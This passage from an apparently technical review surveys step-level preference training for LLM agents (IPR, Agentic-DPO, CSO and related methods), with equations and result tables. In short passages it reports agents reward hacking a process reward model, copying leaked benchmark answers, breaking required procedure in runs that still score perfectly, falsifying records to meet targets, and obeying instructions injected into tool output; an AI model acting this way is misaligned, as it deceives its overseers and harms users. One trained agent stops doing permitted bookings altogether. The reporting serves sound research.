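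$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a^l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid h)} = Q^*(h,a^w) - Q^*(h,a^l)$$

Since $Q^*$ averages over the environment's possible responses, the luck term that affects DPO on whole trajectories doesn't arise. But the label must reflect the true values of the two actions, and the methods below differ mainly in how they try to get such labels.

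### Rollouts along the expert's path

A few months after ETO, *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPR. The method starts with an agent that has already imitated expert trajectories. For each step $t$ of an expert trajectory, the agent receives the expert's first $t-1$ steps as its history, chooses its own action and continues to the end.

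A frozen copy of the same agent then estimates how good the two actions at step $t$ were. It finishes the task $N = 5$ times after the expert's action and five times after the agent's. The average final reward $R$ over these rollouts is the step reward:

$$\hat r(h_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R\big(\tau^{(i)}\big)$$

Xiong and colleagues count step $t$ as a mistake if the expert's action scores higher than the agent's by more than a threshold and the agent's own attempt also ended with less reward than the expert's. On ALFWorld, where each attempt earns 0 or 1, their threshold of 0.5 means the expert's action must lead to at least three more successes out of five. They then form a remainder contrast from step $t$ onwards. The full loss is the sum of DPO on whole trajectories, DPO on remainders and an SFT anchor. They repeat the process with the improved agent for up to four rounds.

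The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B. For the last three rows, Xiong and colleagues left out one term of the loss at a time and tested only on the new ALFWorld tasks.

| Training | WebShop | Database queries | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on step rewards | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
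| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without remainder contrasts | 66.4 | 58.0 | – | 70.2 |
| IPR without whole-trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | – | 72.4 |
| IPR without the SFT anchor | 61.8 | 31.7 | – | 64.9 |

IPR without remainder contrasts is roughly ETO with an SFT anchor, and it scores about the same as ETO, so IPR's improvement over ETO seems to come from the remainder contrasts. The anchor matters even more, since without it the database score is far below that of plain imitation. Several rounds were also necessary, as the WebShop score was only 63.7 after two. But the score fell from 71.3 to 68.1 when Xiong and colleagues added a fifth round. The results for ETO and IPR are from each method's best round, which inflates both.

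Rollouts measure how well the imitation-trained agent does after an action, and the best agent might do much better. Suppose the right move in a shop is to open a filter menu, but the agent can't yet use it. Its rollouts will then give the right move a low score.

### Models that score steps

A developer can avoid running new rollouts for every pair by training a process reward model, which predicts the value of an action given the history before it. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trains one in repeated rounds. In each round, the agent produces 10,000 trajectories. Choudhury averages the final rewards of trajectories that share the same history and action, and trains the process reward model to predict these averages. The agent then proposes two actions after the same history, the process reward model ranks them, and DPO trains the agent on the resulting pair,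 which differs in only one action.

On new ALFWorld tasks, the success rate of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 64.9% to 88.1% in three rounds. After training, it reached 91.0% when the agent proposed 16 actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score from the process reward model.

A learned score can also mislead. In one run, success peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the score from the process reward model kept rising. The agent had learned to produce actions that the model overrated, a failure known as reward hacking. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge when this happened, but they all rose together.

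Choudhury also trained the process reward model on pairs of actions instead of absolute values, and the results were about the same. It is often easier to say which of two actions is better than to score either one, but the pairs may have been too scarce to help, since few histories occurred more than once and the rest supplied none. Developers who want many step-level pairs therefore usually have to create them by branching.

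A variant called InversePRM needs no outcome labels. It writes the reward for one step as the difference between two successive values,

$$r(h,a) = Q(h,a) - \gamma\, Q(h',a')$$

where $h'$ is the next history and $a'$ is the action the current agent would take there. Training raises this difference on the expert's steps and lowers it on the agent's. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, the agent reached 86.6% after two rounds, against 63.4% for imitation of the same demonstrations and 91.0% for the expert. This could help with preferences about conduct, where rollouts scored on task success don't help. In the kitchen example, a model trained to recognise the expert's behaviour could learn that the expert asks about the letter. It could equally learn to reward habits of the expert that don't matter.

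Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, obtain action values from Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree in which each node is a history and each branch an action. It repeatedly follows the most promising path, tries several new actions at the end of it, runs the agent onward from each, and uses the final rewards to update the averages along the path. To decide which path is promising, it picks the node $h$ with the highest

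$$V(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln N(\text{parent of } h)}{N(h)}}$$

where $V$ is the average reward so far, $N$ counts visits and $\eta$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches.

Zhai and colleagues then take the best trajectory in the finished tree and pair the action taken at each step with the lowest-valued alternative. They use DPO on these pairs of actions to train a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters, leaving the agent unchanged. The trained model's log-ratio, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, estimates an action's value. During a task, the agent proposes five actions and executes the one with the highest estimate.

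With this help, a small agent's average WebShop reward rose from 0.30 to 0.61, while ETO raised it to 0.53. The same value model raised GPT-4-turbo's reward from 0.58 to 0.64, although that agent had produced none of the training data. With a value model trained on whole-trajectory pairs, the small agent reached 0.50. So trajectory labels contain usable information about single steps, as the theory in *From r to Q* predicts, but step labels gave a better model. The test had only 100 shopping tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

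Tree search also connects these methods to reinforcement learning. Unlike Zhai's approach, *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates the agent itself. It derives an approximate gradient for comparisons within one tree. This gradient raises the probability of winning continuations from a shared history and lowers that of losing ones, which is close to a remainder contrast.

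### Agentic-DPO

All the methods so far need an environment in which the agent can act many times. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, do without one. They assume that the expert's action is right and look for the mistake the agent is most likely to make in its place. At each expert history they proceed as follows:

1. Sample four possible next actions from the current agent, without carrying them out.
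2. Discard any that a program can't parse, and any equivalent to the expert's action, meaning the same tool with the same arguments once differences in formatting are removed.
3. From the rest, take the action to which the agent gives the highest probability. If none is left, skip this step.
4. Form a single-action contrast with the expert's action as the preferred one.

The third rule focuses training on plausible errors. The agent's errors change as it learns, so Chen and Yuille repeat the sampling for up to five rounds.

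Actions vary greatly in length, from a short click to a paragraph addressed to a customer. A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so long actions would dominate the loss. Chen and Yuille therefore scale $\beta$ by the length of the longer action:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a^w|, |a^l|)}}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens. With their setting of $\beta = 0.008$, a pair whose longer action has 100 tokens gets 0.0008.

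With an SFT anchor on the expert's actions, the total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

The last component deals with format. The text of an action expresses a decision, but it also follows a particular notation, and the loss can't tell these apart. For an action written in format $\phi$, Chen and Yuille split the log-probability into a part $G$ that depends on the decision and a part $H$ that depends on the notation. Apart from the reference terms, the margin is then approximately

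$$\big[G(a^w \mid h) - G(a^l \mid h)\big] + \big[H(\phi \mid h, a^w) - H(\phi \mid h, a^l)\big]$$

Training could increase the second bracket without changing the decision. To prevent this, Chen and Yuille rewrite each pair in several formats. For example, the same customer lookup might appear as a plain-text call or between special tags, and the tool might be called `find_user_id_by_name_zip` or `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`. Both actions in a pair always use the same format. If the formats are well balanced, their effects on the second bracket average out, while every version of the pair pushes the first bracket in the same direction.

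Another kind of rewriting inserts a wrong tool call and its error message into the history just before the expert's step, so the agent learns to continue correctly after a mistake.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation for tau-bench. StableToolBench tests the use of software tools, and Mind2Web tests single actions on recorded websites. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is an online reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. DFT is a modified form of imitation that uses no wrong actions.

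| Training | tau-bench retail (%) | StableToolBench (%) | Mind2Web (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 21.7 ± 2.2 | 78.5 | 45.6 |
| SFT with rewriting | 23.8 ± 4.2 | 92.2 | 52.4 |
| DFT | 33.0 ± 3.0 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| ETO | 20.9 ± 11.8 | 92.5 | 56.8 |
| GRPO | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 88.6 | – |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 94.1 | 64.4 |

On tau-bench, the scores of Agentic-DPO and GRPO are too close to tell which is better. A training step takes 1.6 times as long as an SFT step for Agentic-DPO and 13.6 times as long for GRPO, because GRPO needs new conversations with a simulated customer throughout training. ETO's poor result is less informative than it looks. With a 4-billion-parameter model, ETO scored 32.6%, with little variation between runs, compared with 38.5% for Agentic-DPO.

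Chen and Yuille also removed parts of the method and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench:

| Version | Standard tasks (%) | Altered tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with rewriting | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 |
| Without SFT before preference training | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the SFT anchor | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Without rewriting | 88.0 | 76.6 |

Without initial SFT, the model never learned to write actions that the program could parse. Rewriting helped mainly on the altered tasks, in which tools have different names or descriptions, and it also helped with kinds of alteration absent from training.

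The anchor result complicates the case for comparisons. Without the anchor, preference training left the model worse than SFT with rewriting (72.5% against 83.4%). Chen and Yuille prove that at the start of preference training, with wrong actions sampled at random from the model, the comparison and the anchor push the model in the same direction, with strengths $\beta/2$ and $\lambda$. In their settings these are 0.004 and 0.5, so the anchor is 125 times as strong before length scaling, which weakens the comparison further.

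The anchor also applies only to the selected steps, where the agent still makes mistakes. Some of the gain may therefore come from additional imitation at difficult steps. DFT's results also suggest this, since it achieved more than half of the improvement on tau-bench without using any wrong actions. An experiment that kept the anchor at the selected steps and dropped the comparison would show how much the comparison contributes.

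### Step labels from people

People can judge steps directly, including for qualities that no program checks. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements for simulated characters who organise and attend social events. Whenever a character had to plan, speak, act or decide how important a memory was, GPT-4o proposed three options. One of eight annotators saw the same information as the character and chose the best option or wrote a better one. Over four weeks and 30 events, this produced 57,239 preference pairs.

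Gao, Sheng and colleagues trained three open models on the chosen options with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO. They tested the models on ten new events, with two other language models as judges. On a five-point scale, SFT raised the average scores by 0.50 to 0.74 points, depending on the criterion. DPO then added 0.21 points for being in the right place and 0.08 for the quality of interactions, but made almost no difference on the other three criteria. The human choices helped more by showing the models good decisions than by contrasting them with bad ones.

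Training also changed behaviour over whole simulations. One model's characters spent 8% of their time coordinating events before it and 36% afterwards, and their overall use of time became much more like that of human-controlled characters. This is some evidence against the worry that training on single steps makes an agent short-sighted.

A language model would have been a poor substitute for the annotators. When Gao, Sheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank its own options, its top-ranked option matched the human choice in 40% of decisions about actions and 29% of decisions about the importance of memories. Picking at random would match about 33% of the time.

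This dataset can't show how often people agree with one another, because only one person judged each step. In *AgentProcessBench*, two trained annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. They could consult official solutions and labels from three language models, so unaided annotators might agree less. The language models' labels matched the final human ones only 67% to 72% of the time.

Labels made for evaluation may also need changing before they are used for training. Fan and colleagues told annotators to mark a step as incorrect if it depends on an earlier error that the agent has not yet corrected. This makes labels more consistent, but it penalises actions that were reasonable given the earlier error.

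### Noise, cost and coverage

Gao and colleagues, who described the granularity mismatch, object that a limited number of rollouts gives each step a noisy label, and the evidence supports them. In IPR's WebShop data, rankings from the rollouts matched those of an independent scoring rule for at most 82% of action pairs. In one of Choudhury's runs with 10,000 rollouts, errors in the process reward model cut the success rate from 64% to 32% before it recovered.

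The usual reply is to discard pairs whose scores are close. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, run rollouts after both the expert's and the agent's action, prefer whichever action scores higher, and keep the pair only if the gap exceeds a threshold. This reduces the number of wrong labels, though it also discards steps where the difference is small but real.

Noise may not be the only reason for the collapse Song and colleagues saw with single-action pairs. They also used no SFT anchor, and both IPR and Agentic-DPO deteriorated sharply without one.

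Agentic-DPO avoids sampling noise but introduces a different error by assuming that every action not equivalent to the expert's is worse. If the expert sweeps the floor before wiping the table and the agent would do the reverse, the pair penalises a harmless choice. More samples can't correct this, because the assumption itself is wrong. Guan and colleagues' method can rank the agent's action above the expert's, but it needs rollouts to do so.

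Gao and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that some actions are useful only as part of a sequence. To fetch an apple from a fridge, an agent must go to the fridge, open it and take the apple. In principle, the value of the first action includes the benefit of the others. But if the agent running the rollouts usually fails to open the fridge, going there will appear worthless.

Rollouts also require a lot of computation. IPR needs about 90 rollouts to score both actions at the first nine steps of a ten-step expert trajectory, while ETO needs a single attempt. Xiong and colleagues report that IPR takes three times as long to train as ETO. They reduced the computation by training a model to predict step rewards. This version scored 68.9 on WebShop, better than ETO but below the 71.3 they obtained with rollouts. Branching also requires an environment that can return to an earlier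 point, which is easy in a simulated house and often impossible on a live website. Agentic-DPO needs neither rollouts nor branching, but it needs expert trajectories.

Because they depend on experts, IPR and Agentic-DPO compare actions only after histories that an expert produced. This is their most serious limitation, since a deployed agent will soon reach histories that no expert produced. Chen and Yuille acknowledge this, and the errors they insert cover only simple cases.

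Guan and colleagues found that in human expert trajectories on WebShop, only about 0.1% of actions went to the next page of results, the previous page or the home page. Agents trained with ETO and IPR did this in 0.35% and 0.11% of their actions, so they tended to buy the best item they had already found. An expert who knows where the product is doesn't need to search, so comparisons along that expert's path can't teach an agent to search.

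One remedy is to use experts that do search. Guan and colleagues had GPT-4o explore the shop while taking structured notes on dead ends and partial matches, and they kept the detours in the training data. Another is to mix expert histories with histories from the agent's own attempts. When Choudhury drew half the training histories from each, success after the first round was 82%, compared with 73.9% for the agent's histories alone.

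## The case for training only at the steps that decide

Ten of the twelve steps in the kitchen example do not affect the preference. A developer who builds a preference pair at one of those ten has to mark one action as better when neither is, so the label reflects chance or the habits of whoever supplied the preferred action. Sparse contrast trains the agent only on pairs from decision points.

IPR and Agentic-DPO already skip steps where they find no mistake by the agent. Supporters of sparse contrast also want evidence that a step changed the result before they train on it.

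A theorem in *GPO* (2025), which trains reasoning models on critical steps, suggests that skipping neutral steps should cost little. Suppose both actions in each pair come from the reference policy, and the preferred one is whichever has the higher advantage $A$ under that policy. DPO on such pairs then has the same solution as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(h_t,a_t)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

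This amounts to imitating the reference policy's actions, with more weight on the better ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, an action that raises the chance of success by 0.5 gets a weight of about 2.7. At a neutral step every action has a weight of 1, so the best solution here too is to copy the reference policy. In theory, leaving neutral steps out of the data does not change the result, as long as the reference policy behaves well there. With real data, keeping them mostly adds label errors. In tests on reasoning problems, concentrating DPO on critical steps raised all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points.

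### First errors in mathematical reasoning

An early version of the idea comes from mathematics. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, observed that a wrong solution usually starts well and goes wrong somewhere in the middle. They therefore built pairs that contain only the first wrong step and a replacement for it:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and only solutions with a wrong final answer go forward.
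2. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first error, step $k$.
3. The model continues several times from the $k-1$ correct steps. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred action, and the wrong step $k$ becomes the dispreferred one.

Since a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, a person or GPT-4 may also need to check the replacements.

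With 5,000 preference pairs for each method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% on MATH before preference training, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. The scores for a 72-billion-parameter model were 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%, respectively. The test has 5,000 problems, so Step-DPO's lead over DPO is about 40 problems for the small model, which could be chance, and about 80 for the large one.

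The source of the preferred step also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote the corrections, the small model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues explain that the model gives GPT-4's wording such a low probability that it is hard to raise through training.

In 2025, Xu, Mao and colleagues objected in *Full-Step-DPO* that this method ignores every step except the first error and depends on people or GPT-4 to find it. They trained a process reward model to score every step in a solution and used those scores in the loss.

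*TGPO* (2025) proposes a compromise for web agents. It merges many attempts into a tree and builds pairs wherever they branch, then multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$w = \frac{|r_w - r_l|}{\sigma(R_s)}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two branches and $\sigma(R_s)$ is the spread of rewards at that point in the tree. The weight is supposed to favour important decisions. But if only two branches leave a page, the gap between them is a fixed multiple of their spread, and the weight is the same whether the decision was crucial or trivial.

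The first error is also easier to define in mathematics than in an agent's work. A false equation is false whatever follows, but a poorly worded search may still return the right page, and an agent that opens the wrong page can go back. Researchers therefore need another way to test whether an agent's step mattered.

### Imitating only the critical steps

In *ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads each expert trajectory and selects at most 30% of its steps for training. It selects steps where the expert makes a plan, notices key information, takes an action that clearly advances the task, or corrects an earlier mistake. The agent still reads the whole trajectory, but the imitation loss covers only the selected steps.

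Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten environments and also tested it on four held-out ones. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Steps included in the loss | Familiar environments | Held-out environments |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7 | 27.2 |
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| 30%, selected by GPT-4o | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| 30%, at random | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30%, from those GPT-4o rejected | 56.2 | 29.9 |
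| 30% that the model found hardest to predict | 53.2 | 22.1 |

In familiar environments, training on the steps GPT-4o selected scored 6 points higher than training on randomly selected steps. In held-out environments the two scored the same, so the gain over full trajectories there seems to come from training on fewer steps, regardless of which ones. But when training used only 20% or 10% of the steps, GPT-4o's selection scored about 2 points higher in held-out environments.

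Training on the rejected steps worked much worse than training on a random sample, which includes some critical steps. Removing the critical steps from the data was therefore more harmful than mixing them with others.

The last row shows a risk of selecting steps where the agent and the expert disagree. A step can be hard to predict because it is important or because the expert phrases things oddly. Selecting by difficulty picked up both kinds of step, and the agent performed worse in held-out environments than it had before training.

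To check GPT-4o's judgement, Chen and colleagues also selected steps by how much each step changed the success rate of five rollouts. They tried this in two environments, and the resulting agents scored about the same as those trained on the steps GPT-4o chose.

Another experiment started the untrained model just after a critical step in the expert's trajectory. Its success rate rose from 55% to 76% in one environment and from 18% to 44% in another. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can handle the non-critical steps on its own. But an agent that starts partway through also has less left to do, and they report no comparison with starting it after non-critical steps.

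### Critical Step Optimization

ATLAS selects steps but never shows the agent a wrong action. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, combine selection with preference pairs. Their method, CSO, starts from the agent's own failures, so the histories are ones that the agent really reaches. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and Li and colleagues keep only the failed attempts.
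2. At each step of a failed attempt, a stronger expert model reads the same history and proposes five alternative actions.
3. A process reward model scores the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. For each alternative above 0.65, the agent returns to that step, takes the alternative action and continues on its own to the end.
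5. If this new attempt succeeds, the alternative and the original action form a single-action contrast.

In the fourth step, the agent, rather than the expert, finishes the attempt, so the rollout tests whether the alternative helps this agent. An expert might rescue a mediocre action, or succeed from a position that the agent could not use.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is both the expert and the process reward model. Its scoring rubric gives 35% of the weight to correct code, 25% to relevance, 20% to building on earlier steps, 15% to the use of available information and 5% to the quality of the reasoning. The agent is CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate successful trajectories. It is trained using DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ for up to two rounds, with the previous round's model as the reference policy.

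The loss has no SFT anchor, although IPR and Agentic-DPO both deteriorated without one. The small number of pairs and the high $\beta$ may explain the difference, since both limit how far the agent drifts, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

*CausalFlow* (2026) diagnoses failed attempts by repairing a step and rerunning the attempt. It produces similar pairs of a faulty step and its repair, but leaves training on them to future work.

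Li and colleagues tested CSO on GAIA-Text-103, the 103 GAIA questions that require no images or other media, and on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 web research tasks. The third column gives the GAIA percentages as numbers of questions.

| Training | GAIA-Text-103 (%) | Correct answers | XBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SFT) | 35.9 | 37 | 23 |
| SFT on the agent's own successes | 34.9 | 36 | 20 |
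| ETO | 38.9 | 40 | 22 |
| DPO at every step | 38.9 | 40 | 25 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 46 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 51 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 scored 45.6% on GAIA with the same software, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.1%. The fourth method, which Li and colleagues call "Step-DPO", follows Choudhury's approach and builds a preference pair at every step from the process reward model's scores. It is different from the Step-DPO method used in mathematics.

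That row is the most direct test of sparse contrast because both methods used the same scorer. CSO answered 11 more questions, but it also checked its labels with rollouts, while DPO at every step used the scores without this check. Some of the difference must therefore come from better labels rather than fewer steps.

### How firm the gains are

CSO leads IPR by five questions. A score near 50% on 103 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so a different set of questions could easily reverse the order. Li and colleagues report results from three runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. CSO's 14-question lead over SFT is harder to attribute to chance. CSO also came first on XBench, again by a small margin.

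The test may also partly measure how an agent uses leaked answers. The rubric Claude uses for scoring includes a penalty for actions that copy answers from online copies of the GAIA dataset, which suggests that agents sometimes find these copies.

CSO's results also depend heavily on the expert model. On GAIA's easiest level, which has 39 questions, CSO raised the score from 46.2% to 61.5% with Claude as the expert, to 53.8% with GPT-4.1, and to 56.4% with the open model Qwen3-235B. IPR also scored 56.4%.

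The paper's headline claim is that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of trajectory steps. The experiment behind it compared three ways of choosing pairs:

| Selection | Pairs | GAIA-Text-103 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and rollouts | 671 | 49.5 |
| Rollouts only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Scores only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

The 16% appears to be 671 divided by 4,126. If so, it is the proportion of high-scoring pairs that passed the rollout test, and the denominator leaves out every step the scorer already rejected. The proportion of all steps is probably much lower. That would strengthen the case that few steps need training, but the 16% can't serve as an estimate of how many steps decide an outcome.

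The comparison in the table is more useful than the percentage. After training with some 3,500 additional unverified pairs, the agent answered about six fewer questions correctly. Some of those pairs probably came from neutral steps. In others, the expert's action may have been good but of no use to this agent, or the agent may have failed later for another reason. The experiment therefore shows that unreliable pairs are harmful, but it does not establish that neutral steps are.

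The middle row shows that without CSO's scorer, rollouts found nearly three times as many steps where an alternative turned failure into success, and the agent learned just as well from them. Either the scorer misses most of the decision points, or many of the extra successes happened by chance.

Rollouts can also miss decision points. Suppose an agent makes mistakes at steps 4 and 9, and either one is enough to ruin the attempt. Correcting step 4 doesn't help if the agent repeats its mistake at step 9, so CSO discards a good correction. A second round may recover it, once the agent has learned to handle step 9. Difficult tasks with many possible mistakes will still yield few pairs, and CSO did no better than IPR on GAIA's hardest level.

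Other choices in the method made little difference. Where the paired actions came from had a larger apparent effect:

| Preferred action | Dispreferred action | GAIA-Text-103 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Agent | 49.5 |
| Expert | Expert | 46.6 |
| Agent | Agent | 42.7 |

This seems to contradict Lai and colleagues, who got better results from the model's own corrections than from GPT-4's. One possible reason is that CSO keeps an expert action only if the agent can succeed after it, which removes some corrections the agent can't use. The differences are also small, at only three and seven questions.

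CSO uses a moderate number of tokens by the paper's own accounting. Beyond the agent's initial attempts, preparing one round of data takes about 168 million tokens, compared with 141 million for DPO at every step and 212 million for ETO. The CSO figure covers scoring and rollouts, with no separate entry for the five alternatives that the expert writes at every step. These totals also don't reflect differences in price, since a token from Claude costs more than one from an 8-billion-parameter agent.

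Li and colleagues then repeated the training for several rounds and tested on GAIA's easiest level. ETO improved at first, but by the third round it had fallen below the SFT model it started from. IPR levelled off at 56.4%, while CSO reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there in the third. They attribute ETO's decline to its penalties on sound steps in failed attempts, which gradually make the agent unlearn those steps. This fits the original ETO results, where improvement stopped after one or two rounds. However, ETO also compares the agent with an expert whose style differs from its own, which may also contribute to the decline. The test has only 39 questions, so each one is worth 2.6 points.

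### When both attempts succeed

CSO defines a decision point as a step where another action turns failure into success. This definition excludes the kitchen example, because the agent that throws away the earphones and the letter still tidies the kitchen. Its attempt therefore counts as a success, and CSO drops it at the first stage.

Keeping successful attempts wouldn't solve the problem, since rollouts can't tell the two actions apart when both end in a tidy kitchen.

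Checking only the outcome can even reverse the preference. Suppose the agent asks about the letter, waits for a reply and runs out of steps before the kitchen is tidy. Throwing the letter away instead would have turned this failure into a success. If the expert proposed that and the scorer approved it, the resulting pair would teach the agent to discard other people's letters. A sensible expert is unlikely to propose it, but the scorer's rubric doesn't cover the owner's interests.

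Cao and colleagues showed that violations are common in successful runs. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on the successor to tau-bench and found agents ignoring required procedure. A Claude agent often wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. In 11 instances, an agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Both violations can leave the final database, and therefore the score, unchanged.

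### Pairs marked by a rule

Some agents already run behind a guardrail, a program or model that checks each proposed action and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Its verdicts can serve as step labels with almost no extra work and no rollouts. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives a recipe for a web agent. At every step, the developer records the verdict, the web address, a fingerprint of the page's contents and the goal. If two attempts reached the same page with the same goal, and one action passed while the other failed, the two actions form a preference pair. In one example, the goal requires a high-priority ticket, so setting the priority field to "High" passes and setting it to "Low" fails.

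Verma reports no results for this recipe. It treats the page as the state, which is a weakness because the same page can follow different histories. Suppose a customer has confirmed a refund in one attempt but not in the other. Clicking "refund" is then right only in the first, but the recipe would mark the same click as both preferred and dispreferred. Teaching a rule that depends on earlier events requires pairs with a shared history, or at least a prompt that includes the relevant part of it.

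*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) tested pairs marked by a rule checker. The experiments use AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks where an attacker may plant instructions in the text a tool returns. The checker is a fixed program derived from a written policy. One rule allows a bank transfer only to a recipient the account holder named. To apply such rules, the program tracks which text came from the user and which from a tool.

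The agent, Qwen3-8B, attempted each training task several times. In each preference pair, the preferred trajectory completed the task without a violation. The dispreferred one contained a violation, and Yu cut it off immediately after the first forbidden call. The dispreferred trajectory therefore always ends with a wrong action, but training also makes the sound steps before that action somewhat less likely.

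Yu then changed the kind of dispreferred trajectories and kept the preferred ones the same. The table shows results on held-out tasks under attack, averaged over three training runs where available.

| Dispreferred trajectories | Attempts with a violation (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| None (SFT on compliant successes) | 28.8 | 40.2 |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9 | 41.0 |
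| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 22.0 | 40.2 |
| Any failures | 20.2 | 45.1 |
| Violations, cut at the forbidden call | 10.3 | 39.9 |

The agent learned nothing about the rules from pairs with failures but no violations. Training on just 113 pairs with violations cut the violation rate by nearly two-thirds compared with SFT alone, so a small set of pairs can change how an agent behaves if the labels are about its conduct.

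Yu also tested whether it matters where the trajectory ends. Cutting the same violating trajectories at a random point gave a violation rate of 16.9%, compared with 9.2% for cutting at the forbidden call, with one training run each. On the tasks that every version could attempt without technical errors, the gap was 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 17.3. Choosing attempts that contain a violation therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Cutting at the violation probably helped further, but the evidence is weak.

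The same checker labelled the training data and measured the violations, so the agent may have learned some of the checker's quirks. In 26 of 71 successful training attempts that contained a forbidden call, the checker had objected to something the user had asked for. One training run also cut the completion rate on held-out travel tasks that require a change, such as a booking, from 64% to zero, though only six travel tasks were held out. According to Yu, this kind of training works best when the data show each restricted action in both permitted and forbidden circumstances. Otherwise the agent can satisfy the rule by never using the tool.

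Some violations, such as leaving the kitchen tap running, don't belong to any one action. A language model can sometimes trace them to a particular turn, and Cao and colleagues asked their language-model judge to name the turn at which each failure occurred. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* uses no step labels. A judge compares pairs of complete attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward is its number of wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

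The number of rule-marked pairs also depends on how often the agent breaks the rules. Uyar's small study, *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*, used ODCV-Bench, which puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target that they can reach by cheating, for instance by falsifying records. A program found the first seriously unsafe action in each run, and templates supplied safe replacements for that action alone. The 7-billion-parameter agent produced only 36 such actions in 384 runs, and these yielded 72 pairs from 9 of the 24 training scenarios.

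Training on these pairs didn't help. On eight test scenarios, the rate of serious violations was 6.25% before training, 12.5% after DPO and 18.75% after SFT on the safe replacements alone. Each figure comes from 48 runs, so only three more runs had serious violations after DPO and six more after SFT. The agent's success rate fell from 12.5% to zero with both methods.

Yu's agent learned from only 113 pairs, so the small number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that Yu's preferred trajectories were the agent's own attempts and had completed the task. Uyar's templates included replacements that declared the task infeasible or referred it to someone else, and nobody checked whether the agent could still complete the task after them.

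## The case for comparing groups of steps

CSO and Agentic-DPO both reduce a preference to a single action. This works for the kitchen letter example, because throwing the letter away is wrong whatever the agent does next. It works less well for fetching an apple, because going to the fridge and opening the door are useful only if the agent then takes the apple. Some researchers therefore compare short runs of consecutive steps, each covering roughly one sub-task.

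One argument for comparing groups of steps is that sub-tasks such as fetching an object recur across many tasks, so a preference about how to do them should be reusable. Another is that groups may make better use of a small number of rollouts. For example, an agent that often fails to open the fridge will succeed more often in rollouts that start after it has taken the apple out. The average outcome of the rollouts is about as noisy as it is for single steps, but the difference between a good and a bad attempt is larger.

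### Hierarchical Preference Learning

Gao and colleagues, who named the granularity mismatch, published a method based on this idea at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Hierarchical preference learning (HPL) starts from an agent that has imitated expert trajectories, and cuts those trajectories into groups. The paper compares four ways of cutting:

- "Fixed-N" divides every trajectory into three groups of equal length.
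- "Fixed-K" puts three steps in every group.
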